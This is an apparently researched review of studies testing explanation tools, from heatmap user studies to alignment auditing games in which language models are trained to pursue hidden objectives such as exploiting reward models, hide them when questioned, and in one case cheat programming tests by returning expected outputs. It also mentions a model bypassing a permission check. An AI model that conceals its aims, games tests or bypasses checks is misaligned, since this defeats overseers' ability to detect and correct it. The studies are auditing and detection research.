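If people do badly with a heatmap, the method that produced it may be at fault. Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) tried to rule this out in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development* by using simple rules to make artificial heatmaps designed to point to the right answer.

Participants compared two models that were supposed to detect trains and buses. One had learned from correct labels, and the other from images of cars, vans and trucks mislabelled as trains and buses. After studying 32 examples, participants answered 15 questions, mostly about which model was more likely to be right on a new image. If a model detected a train or bus, its artificial heatmap highlighted a vehicle, or a rectangular area if there was no vehicle. If it detected neither, the heatmap highlighted some other object. When the models agreed, the more confident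 one had the brighter highlight. Someone who knew these rules could have answered every question about a single image correctly.

In a second task, participants predicted whether blurring part of an image would change a model's answer. The artificial heatmaps gave useful hints but didn't always reveal the correct prediction.

| What participants saw | Choosing the better model | Predicting the effect of blur |
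|---|---|---|
| No heatmaps | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
| SmoothGrad, examples and questions | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| GradCAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| GradCAM, examples and questions | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Artificial, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| Artificial, examples and questions | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without heatmaps after correction for multiple comparisons. People who saw artificial heatmaps throughout chose the better model 75.6% of the time, 7.8 points more than people who saw no heatmaps. An ideal reader could have gained about 32 points, so people got roughly a quarter of the possible benefit. The heatmaps contained nearly everything people needed, so the gain was limited by how people interpreted them.

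However, participants weren't told the rules they needed to read the answers from the heatmaps. One participant concluded that a model was mistaking rectangular shapes for trains. This was a sensible reading of a highlighted rectangle, but the rectangle came from the researchers' rule rather than from anything the model had detected. A short lesson on reading the heatmaps might have raised scores a great deal, so the experiment doesn't show how well people could do with training.

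The experiment was also very small. The researchers excluded one of the 43 participants, which left about six in each group and little statistical power. The reported margins of error imply that the true effect of the artificial heatmaps on choosing a model could be anywhere from a loss of 5 points to a gain of 21. That range is probably too narrow, because answers from the same person tend to be alike.

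In their written descriptions of the models, five of the 12 people with artificial heatmaps noted that one model mistook cars or other vehicles for trains and buses, compared with one of the six without heatmaps. In the blurring task, the model's answer never changed if it had detected no train or bus in the original image. Five of the six people without heatmaps noted this simple pattern, but only three of the 24 with SmoothGrad or GradCAM did. Heatmaps may have drawn people's attention to details of single images and away from the pattern across images.

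### Asking a chatbot about the plots

If readers are the limiting factor, letting them ask questions might help. Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* with 42 people in professional jobs, who predicted how many bicycles a rental service would hire out in an hour. They had help from an additive model and plots of how each input, such as temperature or wind speed, affected its prediction. The researchers had deliberately weakened the model by training it on less data, so some of its curves were implausible, including one that showed more rentals at higher wind speeds.

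One group could question an assistant that was based on an OpenAI language model and had access to the prediction model. The other had a fixed list of questions and answers about reading the plots. Everyone practised on 16 cases and learned the true number of rentals after each. They then made predictions for new cases without the assistant or the list, so the experiment measured what they had learned.

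| | Assistant | Fixed questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in rentals | 100.73 | 97.87 |
| Questions about the model answered correctly | 50% | 47% |
| Regions of large error identified | 34% | 31% |

Across both groups, people's average error was 99.31 rentals, significantly lower than the model's 120.56 (p < 0.001). This doesn't show that the explanations helped. The model did badly on half of the cases, and anyone who knows that people avoid cycling in strong wind could correct some of its mistakes. Participants had also seen the right answers during practice. The experiment had no arm without the plots and no arm without any assistance, so it can't separate these causes from any effect of the explanations.

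The assistant produced no measurable gain over the fixed answers on any of the three measures. The data are too imprecise to justify Kruschel and colleagues' view that a much larger sample would be unlikely to change this substantially. Based on the reported statistics, the assistant could have improved people's predictions by about 10 rentals or worsened them by about 15. A 10-rental improvement would be nearly half as large as people's advantage over the model. Participants also made only modest use of the assistant, so the result is weak evidence about developers who have a strong reason to question a model at length. The researchers are planning a larger study that includes a group with no assistance.

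## Auditing language models with planted behaviours

A language model can have faults that no plot of its inputs would show. It might flatter every user, or slant its answers only when the conversation turns to one country's foreign policy, and it might deny this when asked. Researchers use auditing games to test tools for finding such faults. They train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask investigators to find it without telling them what it is. The researchers know the right answer, as Kaur and colleagues did when they planted faults in census data. If only some investigators have a tool, the difference between their success rate and that of the others is the tool's uplift.

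### Four human teams

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game that four teams of researchers played. It concerned reward models, the AI systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The organisers made up 52 errors that a reward model might make, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that reward models make these errors, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It also exploited errors it had not practised on, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models. The organisers also trained it not to admit this aim.

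Each team first investigated the model freely. The organisers then told the teams about one of the 52 behaviours and asked them to explain its cause and list the others. Three teams succeeded after finding the small part of the training data that described the errors. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed.

Four teams are too few to show that access to the data was decisive. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail for some other reason, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it would be the one without the data. The teams also chose their own methods and probably differed in skill.

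The evidence on explanation tools is even weaker. The best team won after one researcher worked for 90 minutes with a sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's internal activity into features. The team gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and searched the active features until it found one about reward model errors. Anthropic later entered the same sentence into a much simpler tool, a search engine that ranks training documents by similarity of meaning, and it found the relevant documents equally well.

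The sparse autoencoder did better when the researchers started from a recipe to which the model had added chocolate. Searching the training data with this recipe turned up only more recipes, but the autoencoder features active while the model wrote it included some about reward model errors. Switching these features on and off showed that they helped cause the model to add chocolate. However, Anthropic says the work does not establish whether such tools are valuable in real audits, and advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance.

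Estimating the tools' average effect would require many more investigators. But few people have the skills, and nobody can play the same auditing game twice, because they would already know the planted behaviour.

### Investigators that can start again

AI investigators remove this obstacle, because an experimenter can start hundreds of runs of an AI agent from the same state and give only some of them the tool. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic had such an agent play the game about reward models, with access to chat, the training data and interpretability tools. The agent won 13% of single runs. Many runs failed because the agent stuck with an early idea, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%.

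The increase from 13% to 42% comes from extra effort, not from a tool. Four independent runs would do about as well if somebody could always recognise the right answer among them, since

1 − 0.87⁴ ≈ 43%.

A fair test of a tool therefore has to give both arms the same number of runs.

Anthropic reports that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning the game. However, the researchers had also used this game to develop the agent, so the result may not hold for other games. The agent also lost track of long investigations in ways a person wouldn't, so the tools that helped it might not be the ones that help people. The agent investigated the same model in every run, so more runs would give a more precise estimate of how well it does on that model, but not of how well it finds other hidden behaviours.

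### Fifty-six models with secrets

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the game to 56 models, all built from Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours. Some, such as flattery, appear in almost every conversation, while others appear only in particular settings. For example, some models give nothing but praise to people who say they work at Anthropic.

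The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which a fictional AI had shown the behaviour, and these models then played the role of that AI.

Many of these models admitted the behaviour when asked. Sheshadri and colleagues report that models that had learned it from documents did so on about 51% of test prompts, and models that had learned it from conversations on about 9%. The researchers therefore trained the models to hide the behaviour, using two methods. One used only good examples, in which the model did not reveal the behaviour. The other also used bad examples, in which the model admitted it, and this reduced admissions to about 2% or less. With 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways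 of hiding them, there were 56 models.

The investigator was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. In the baseline configuration it could only chat with the target model and write the target's background instructions. In each of the twelve other configurations it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each target model in each of the 13 configurations, for a total of about 11,600 runs. Each configuration's success rate is an average over 896 runs, but those runs cover only 14 behaviours.

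This scoring did not penalise wrong guesses, and every target had a planted behaviour to find. A real auditor must also avoid flagging harmless models, so Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included some in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of the two harmless models. Someone who knew that three of the five models were saboteurs would have a one in ten chance of guessing correctly. The saboteurs also had not been trained to conceal their sabotage.

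### Tools that look inside and tools that don't

Black-box tools use only what goes into a model and what comes out. AuditBench included four:

- Prefilling makes the target begin its answer with words the agent has chosen, such as the start of a confession.
- User sampling has the target write the user's next message instead of its own reply. The messages may reveal what kind of user it met in training.
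- Text completion has the target continue a piece of plain text, outside the chat format.
- Petri is a separate auditing program. The agent could read summaries and transcripts of the 50 most worrying or bizarre conversations Petri had with the target.

Prefilling, user sampling and text completion also came in "scaffolded" versions, in which another AI model wrote up to 100 varied prompts, ran them all on the target and returned the results to the agent.

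White-box tools read or change the target's internal activity. There were five:

- The sparse autoencoder tool gave the agent a list of features that were active while the target processed 50 general questions. Another model had removed features about grammar and groups that did not form a coherent theme.
- An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity in ordinary words. The researchers queried it five times about each position in the same 50 questions.
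- The logit lens treats the activity partway through the network as if it were the final layer's, and shows which words the model would produce next.
- Two steering tools add a fixed pattern to the activity while the target answers. One pattern should make the answers more honest, and the other imitates the effect of prefilling.

### Success by tool and by training method

| What the agent had besides chat | Success rate, all 56 models |
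|---|---|
| Nothing (the baseline) | 35.5% |
| Prefilling, user sampling or text completion | 34.5–35.0% |
| Petri's conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |

The best tool was scaffolded text completion, a black-box method. It found the planted behaviour in over 80% of runs on models that had learned it from documents, but its overall average implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned it from conversations. The tool suits the first group because a model trained on 40,000 documents about its own behaviour tends to produce something similar when asked to continue a text.

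The average effect of the five white-box tools also depended on how the researchers had trained the target.

| The model learned its behaviour from | It learned to hide it from | Change in success with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Good examples | +6.7 points (40.2% to 46.9%) |
| Conversations | Good examples | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Good and bad examples | −3.5 points |
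| Conversations | Good and bad examples | −3.8 points |

Each group contains 14 models, so the four changes count equally, and their average is within half a point of zero. A researcher who had tested only the models in the top row would have reported a clear benefit. On the models in the bottom row, nine of the twelve tools, counting all kinds, did worse than chat alone, and none beat it by more than 2.1 points.

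Results also varied among the five tools. On the models in the top row, honesty steering did 11 points worse than the baseline, so the other four tools must have averaged about 51%, which is 11 points better than the baseline. Activation oracles and the steering tool based on prefilling performed best. Sheshadri and colleagues report little benefit from the logit lens or sparse autoencoders on any group.

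A single case could still make sparse autoencoders look impressive. One model in the top row expressed scepticism about AI regulation whenever it discussed specific laws. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, which listed features about AI governance and regulation. Unlike most single-case demonstrations, this one has a baseline. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16 runs on the same model, and two of the scaffolded black-box tools in 15. The behaviour was also one of six the researchers had used while developing their tools.

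The experiment doesn't settle whether looking inside a model is less useful than questioning it. The sparse autoencoder, logit lens and oracle tools gave the agent a fixed report on 50 questions it had not chosen, while the scaffolded tools could run 100 new prompts per call, guided by the agent's hints. The limit on the agent's work also excluded what the tools returned. *Pando* (2026) recommends comparing each white-box tool with a black-box method that has the same query limit, because a tool may seem to reveal something internal when it has only elicited more from the model. In its own tests, prompting did at least as well as every white-box method when the models' explanations were faithful. When explanations were missing or false, some methods that trace which inputs drove the answer helped.

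### Correct evidence that agents fail to use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked each tool's output on its own for evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the investigator agent succeed. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

Agents often neglect a good tool or use it poorly. In two thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. On document-trained behaviours that the scaffolded version reliably exposed, agents with the plain version succeeded only about 15% of the time. Agents with prefilling often chose opening words that the target would probably have produced anyway. Scaffolding raised the score for text completion by about 23 points without changing the underlying technique, which supports the explanation that agents were using the tool poorly, though some of the gain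 may come from the greater volume of evidence.

Noisy tools can also distract agents from methods that work. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. In half of these runs, the agents used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as self-preservation, which agents with chat alone almost never raised. Honesty steering often made a model claim faults it did not have, and agents then pursued these false leads.

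The remaining cause is that recognising evidence for a known answer is easier than working out the answer. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test results. Its active features included "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", a strong hint to anyone who already knows about the cheating, but the agents responded by asking general questions about puzzles and code. Another model became more excitable as conversations went on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery.

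This also means that one way of measuring the gap overstates it. In one check, a judge who knew the hidden behaviour decided whether a tool's output pointed towards it. The judge could count a hint as strong evidence even if no reasonable investigator would have understood it. Another check avoided this problem by giving the tool's output to a model that did not know the hidden behaviour and asking it for ten guesses.

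Sheshadri and colleagues note that more capable agents may narrow the gap, and much stronger models than Claude Haiku 4.5 now exist. But the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still describes it as an open challenge to get clear gains for agents from tools such as activation oracles.

### Five features and a yes-or-no question

An agent in AuditBench has to hypothesise the hidden behaviour before it can test for it. Guo and colleagues removed that step in a small simulated audit. They trained one language model on online comments that included toxic ones, and another on comments without them. The judge, the language model Qwen3-14B, received a text and a continuation written by one of the two models, and had to classify that model as toxic or not. In some arms it also received descriptions of one to five of the most important sparse-autoencoder features.

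| Features shown | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.02 | 0.01 to 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.05 |

Showing the judge five features raised its accuracy by four percentage points. Three features would have given an ideal decision-maker about 96% of the value of information, but the judge used only a little of the useful information in them. It kept improving with the fourth and fifth, perhaps because repetition made the pattern easier to notice.

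The question named the possible fault, so this shortfall can't be due to the judge failing to think of the right hypothesis. But the judge was not told how often each feature goes with each model, which the ideal decision-maker knows. A few labelled examples might have helped it considerably. The instructions also differed slightly between arms, since only the judge with features was told it was a security analyst. That probably mattered little, because accuracy did not change when the judge was given one feature.

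The judge was an AI model standing in for a person, so the four points estimate the tool's average effect on that model, not on human auditors.

### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training a finished model intensively on one narrow subject. This can leave obvious traces in the model's internal activity, and tools that find these traces might miss a fault that developed gradually during ordinary training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own models.

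Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a behaviour matters (a "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour). They gave small language models one of three harmless quirks: treating false claims about baking cakes as true, favouring Italian food, or bringing up submarines in military discussions. They planted each quirk in seven ways and adjusted the training so that versions with the same quirk showed it about equally often. An AI investigator that saw only the models' answers to unrelated prompts learned almost nothing about most of the quirks, so the successes below came mainly from the tool.

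With an activation oracle, the investigator identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. The rate was 10.8% for models whose makers had mixed the quirk into the data for an original training stage, which is closer to how a natural fault might arise. The researchers also trained new models on the quirky models' answers. With the oracle, the investigator identified the quirk in these new models 16.3% of the time, although they showed the quirks about as often as the models they learned from.

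No simple rule predicted which models would be hard to read. Mixing unrelated material into the training data, a common way to make planting more realistic, lowered the oracle's success in two of eight comparisons, raised it in two and made little difference in four. The oracle also compared each model's activity with that of the original model before planting, an advantage that auditors often lack. The models had about a billion parameters and trivial quirks, so the exact percentages may not apply to larger models.

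Training can also damage a model in ways that affect an audit. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to Train Your Model Organism*, propose that a planted model should show its behaviour, keep its general abilities, and have reasoning and internal activity that look natural on unrelated prompts. They examined 80 models from the Pando suite, which had learned by imitating target answers. These models scored 86% as high as the original model on a test of chat quality and 47% as high on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Retraining them by preference, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to each prompt, recovered much of the loss.

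Wang and colleagues then re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery*. The logit lens revealed more about the quirk in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76). This need not conflict with the finding of Szablewski and colleagues that more realistic models are harder to read, because a model can acquire its quirk in a realistic way and still lose general ability, or the reverse, and the two studies emphasise different tools. These results are correlations, so some other difference between the training methods could explain them.

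Wang and colleagues planted biases in models that answer medical questions. One bias, for example, led the model to recommend lower doses for Asian patients. An AI auditor investigated 163 of these models. Each request for a white-box tool used up two of its 15 turns, so a tool improved the audit only if it helped more than those two turns would have. All three white-box tools helped the auditor find the bias about race, but honesty steering made it worse at finding a bias about age. Auditors without white-box tools did best on models that mentioned the bias in their written reasoning, so the tools had less room to improve the results on those models.

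A tool's average effect can depend as much on the training method as on who uses the tool. Nobody knows which mixture of methods best represents a naturally faulty model, so a tool that helps on several kinds of planted model is a safer choice than one that scores highly on a single kind.

The problem is worst for tools that are trained on models with planted behaviours. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes a model describe its own unusual behaviour, using hundreds of models with known behaviours as examples. The AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time with this tool, compared with 53% with the next-best tool and 44% with the best white-box one. Those comparisons used an earlier run of AuditBench, and the revised figure for its best tool is 58.0%, so the add-on's real lead may be very small.

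Shenoy and colleagues also tested two behaviours that were already in the model before they trained the add-on, as a natural fault would be. The model described these in 8% and 10% of its answers, compared with 22% and 26% when the researchers planted the same behaviours afterwards. Without the add-on, it never mentioned them. The add-on therefore helped, but much less in the more realistic case. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) found no uplift from tools that read a model's activity when nobody had planted the behaviour.

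## Predicting how a language model's behaviour will change

Outside an auditing game, nobody knows for certain why a model behaves oddly, but anyone who can run the model can edit the prompt and see whether the behaviour stops. Karvonen and colleagues used such edits to test explanation tools on behaviours that nobody had planted. They measured simulatability, which here means how well an AI agent with a tool could predict the effect of an edit.

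### From an odd response to its cause

Their method, CHIVE (short for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), finds and investigates behaviours automatically. The main evaluation started from 4,714 prompts, mostly from real conversations between people and chatbots, and had four steps:

1. Sample. The target, the model under study, writes 30 responses to each prompt.
2. Screen. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and flags unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for deciding whether a single response shows the behaviour.
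3. Investigate. An agent tries about 10 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit the target writes 30 new responses, and another model answers the same yes-or-no question about each one.
4. Verify. A judge model scores from 1 to 10 how well the experiments support the agent's explanation. The researchers keep investigations that score at least 8.

In one conversation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function, randomNum(max, min), that picks a random whole number from 0 to max − 1 and adds min. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns a number from 2 to 11, but Gemma's response gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b".

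Other edits helped narrow down the cause of the error. Gemma still made it 93% of the time when given the function without the rest of the script, so the surrounding code was not the cause. The error rate was 57% when the parameters were named "upper" and "lower", and 10% when they were named "multiplier" and "offset". Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did only lowered the rate to 73%. Gemma seems to have taken the range from names that sound like limits, although it had followed the arithmetic correctly.

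### Claims with measured answers

Each investigation supplies up to two true claims and two false ones. Every claim has the same form: a certain edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. If r₀ is the share of responses with the behaviour before the edit and r₁ the share afterwards, the claim counts as

- true if |r₁ − r₀| is at least 50 points;
- false if |r₁ − r₀| is at most 15 points.

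Renaming the parameters changed the error rate by 25/30, or 83 percentage points, so the claim about that edit is true. Removing the rest of the script changed it by about 7 points, so a claim about that edit would be false. The researchers discard edits with effects between 15 and 50 points to reduce the number of wrong labels, because with 30 responses before and after, the standard error of the difference can reach 13 points.

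The labels depend on these measured changes, not on whether anyone finds the explanation convincing. Even if the agent's written account of the cause is incomplete or wrong, the claim about the edit still has the right label. A model judges whether each response shows the behaviour, but it answers the same question for responses from before and after the edit. Another model describes the edit without being given its effect, so the wording can't reveal the answer.

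The false claims are plausible, since each came from an edit the agent thought promising enough to try. For Gemma, the investigations produced 4,433 claims. The researchers kept those that had a concrete cause, held up when an agent repeated the edit, and involved changing only one thing. That left 1,294 claims, of which 682 were true.

### Turning activity into sentences

The predictor, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim and gave the probability that the claim was true. In the baseline arm it had only the conversation to work from. In each of the other arms it could also call one tool up to five times. An activation oracle answered the predictor's questions about the target model's activity over a chosen stretch of text. A sparse autoencoder listed the 15 most active features at each of up to 32 chosen positions. A natural-language autoencoder described the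 activity at each chosen position in writing.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced this last tool. It consists of two language models. The verbaliser receives h, the list of numbers that makes up the target's activity at one layer and one position, and writes a description z. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the numbers. Training adjusts both models to reduce the average squared error,

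E‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's attempt. Dividing this error by the error from always guessing the average activity, and subtracting the result from 1, gives the fraction of variance explained. The autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing in the formula requires readable English, so both models first practise on ordinary summaries of text.

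A false description can still allow a good reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a sentence may be enough to identify a pattern of activity and still be wrong about what that activity does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues themselves found that descriptions often got the theme of a text right but invented details, such as a source that wasn't in the text. Chen (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, reports that with more training the descriptions became more useful for predicting behaviour but contained more unsupported details.

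The tool had improved agents' performance in the auditing game about reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran other tests of how informative the descriptions were, but they acknowledge that a language model given the full text would probably score highly on those too. Those tests could compare one autoencoder with another, but not with reading the conversation. CHIVE makes that comparison with its transcript-only arm.

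### Predictions with and without tools

Karvonen and colleagues scored the predictions by AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They repeated the experiment with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors.

| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
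|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score. Two of them made Gemini considerably worse.

The accuracy of yes-or-no answers shows how the tools affected Opus. The paper gives the percentages for the transcript and the natural-language autoencoder. The other two rows are approximations based on how often each tool changed an answer.

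| What Opus had | Correct when the edit mattered | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 73% | 74% |
| Activation oracle | about 69% | about 76% |
| Natural-language autoencoder | 63% | 81% |
| Sparse autoencoder | about 66% | about 77% |

Overall accuracy was about 73% with the transcript alone and between 71% and 73% with a tool. All three tools made Opus more likely to answer that the edit would have no effect, which raised accuracy on the false claims and lowered it on the true ones. AUROC is the better measure of whether a tool added information, because it doesn't change if the predictor lowers all its probabilities without changing their order.

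The researchers tried several ways to make the tools help, but none produced any uplift. With 2, 5 or 10 calls per claim and 16, 32 or 64 positions per call, the change in Opus's AUROC stayed between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% interval included zero. They also rewrote the instructions by hand, then had Claude Fable 5 spend a night improving the instructions and settings for each tool. For short conversations, they gave the predictor the autoencoder's descriptions of every position at once.

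The result was the same for a second target, Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, and for all 4,433 Gemma claims before filtering. Another comparison of two predictors in the same paper, on about 1,500 claims, had a margin of error of about 0.02 in AUROC. So an average benefit much larger than 0.02 is unlikely on these claims, but a smaller one is possible.

### Successes and failures of the same tool

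The tools changed the predictor's yes-or-no answer on 8% to 16% of claims, so it was not ignoring them. Karvonen and colleagues give examples of changes in both directions from earlier runs with the natural-language autoencoder.

In one case where the descriptions helped, Gemma had recommended MiniLM for building a chatbot, although MiniLM cannot generate text. The edit added that the chatbot must answer in natural language. The descriptions contained no sign that Gemma was distinguishing models that generate text from models that don't, so the predictor concluded that the reminder would not help. The probability it gave to the right answer rose from 0.50 to 0.75. In another case, Gemma misread notation in automatically recovered program code as a trick to "prevent compiler optimizations". The descriptions repeated this idea and mentioned nothing about the code's origin. The predictor inferred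 that Gemma had memorised the association and would repeat it even without the surrounding code, and the probability it gave to the right answer rose from 0.25 to 0.72.

The descriptions misled the predictor when Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" for a user who had not named a channel. Gemma had copied the name from a default setting in an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behaviour. But xqc is also a famous streamer, and the descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor treated the default as irrelevant. The probability it assigned to the right answer fell from 0.56 to 0.32.

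Sometimes the descriptions left out the cause. Given the headline "Gilligans Island Star Gave The Crew More Than Expected", Gemma wrote a story about an actor's secret charity. Replacing "Crew" with "Fans" removed the charity from the story. The description at "Crew" mentioned only a 1960s television show, and the predictor's probability for the right answer fell from 0.34 to 0.20.

Over the full set of claims, the gains from using the tool did not outweigh the losses, though a paper that reported only the first two cases could have made the tool look very useful.

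The tools usually described both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they hardly ever connected the two. In a sample of 479 true claims, the descriptions the predictor requested stated the cause explicitly for only three (0.6%). Checking every position in the text raised this to 1.2%. Weaker clues were more common, appearing for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues alone predicted the labels with an AUROC of 0.60. Adding them to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by only 0.001, so nearly all their useful information was already apparent from the conversation.

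*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* describes a similar problem with another tool. It finds that oracles can answer by paraphrasing nearby text, which looks like a successful reading of the model's internal state. An auditor who already has the text learns little from this.

A reader of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the CHIVE results, asked whether the tools mostly suggested wrong causes or missed the right ones. The shift towards "no effect" suggests that omissions were an important part of the problem. The predictor may take a cause's absence from the descriptions as evidence against it, even though the descriptions rarely mention true causes.

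### Tasks that an edit can settle

A planted behaviour, such as keeping a secret word, often leaves no trace in the conversation. In CHIVE, the cause of a change in behaviour is usually a feature of the prompt, which the predictor can read. The target's activity could still help, because it also depends on how the target processes the prompt. If the activity did contain extra information, these tools didn't make it useful.

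The test covers only tools that read a model's activity. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change it, such as steering, because changing the activity and watching the response comes close to running the experiment whose result the predictor is supposed to predict. Someone with access to the target could make the edit and see the result, so they would never need the predictor. The researchers therefore describe the task as a proxy for cases in which no clean edit exists.

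Samuel Marks, one of the researchers, wrote in the forum discussion that the test was fair and had lowered his confidence in the tools. But he expects them to be most useful where a behavioural test is hard to build. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone because it suspects it is being tested, and researchers can't easily stage a realistic chance to kill a person to check this. Marks also thought the tools could have helped with some CHIVE claims. In one, a model choosing from a list of television shows always picked *Phineas and Ferb* when that show was listed first, but in only 4 of 30 responses when it was listed last. Someone reading the transcript could easily miss that the order mattered, and a tool might have revealed it.

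Some edits may also be impossible to predict without running them, so nobody knows the highest achievable score. It is probably higher than what Opus achieved from transcripts. The researchers trained two Qwen models on the results of thousands of other edits to the models' own prompts. These models predicted new results about as well as Opus did, and slightly better on the unfiltered claims, by 0.015 and 0.033 in AUROC.

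Filtering also limited the main result to behaviours with clear, repeatable causes and excluded rare ones. Many of the remaining behaviours were small mistakes or odd choices in stories. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge in a post about the results that deliberate deception might have a more recognisable pattern inside the model, but they don't find the tools' failure on simpler cases encouraging.

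Anthropic uses such tools in its system cards, the reports it publishes about new models. A card might report that a model that bypassed a permission check regarded doing so as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model would not have bypassed the check had it thought doing so was illegitimate, which is a claim about cause and effect. They regard such claims as "suggestive evidence" when they rest on tool output alone, and note that most of these case studies do not compare the tool's findings with what a person could learn from reading the transcript.

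Karvonen and colleagues made a version of that comparison for four case studies by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. In one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data with translated prompts and untranslated answers. Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every behaviour, the published cause was among each model's first three guesses in at least six of ten attempts. However, Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote their descriptions. An investigator with only a list of guesses would also still have to find out which one was right, so the tool may have saved time by pointing to one of them.

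### Later tests of activity readers

How useful a tool looks can depend on who would otherwise read the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period in which a book was written, or an essay writer's native language. With almost every wording of the question, an autoencoder's descriptions of Qwen's activity led to better guesses than the text did. The descriptions contained information that Qwen had but did not report when asked. But Claude Opus 4.8 guessed much more accurately than Qwen from the text alone, so an auditor with a model that strong has less to gain from the descriptions.

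Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether descriptions reveal why Qwen gave a wrong answer. Qwen saw 30 multiple-choice questions with the right option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. A judge read a description of Qwen's activity at the last mark and estimated whether that mark had caused the mistake. The researchers knew the answer because they had also run the question without the mark. They then improved the autoencoder by giving it activity from more layers and earlier positions, and by penalising false statements. Scores rose on most of their tests but not on this one. They suggest that a model's activity may contain little information about what it would have done with a different prompt, and cite the CHIVE result in support.

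*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports mixed results for activation oracles. On five tasks, such as detecting whether Qwen3.6-27B had lied or changed its opinion to please a user, an oracle had an average AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.828 for GLM-5.3, a larger model that read only the transcript. The oracle was better than GLM-5.3 at predicting features of a response before Qwen had written it, answering 71% of 489 multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 48%.

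Part of that lead probably comes from the oracle being a modified copy of Qwen whose training included predicting Qwen's responses. Qwen itself got 58% when asked directly what it would write. The remaining 13 points could come from reading the activity, from the extra training, or from both. The experiment compared the oracle with other predictors, but did not test whether an agent predicts better with the oracle than without it. Still, an oracle may be more useful before an auditor has a finished response to read.

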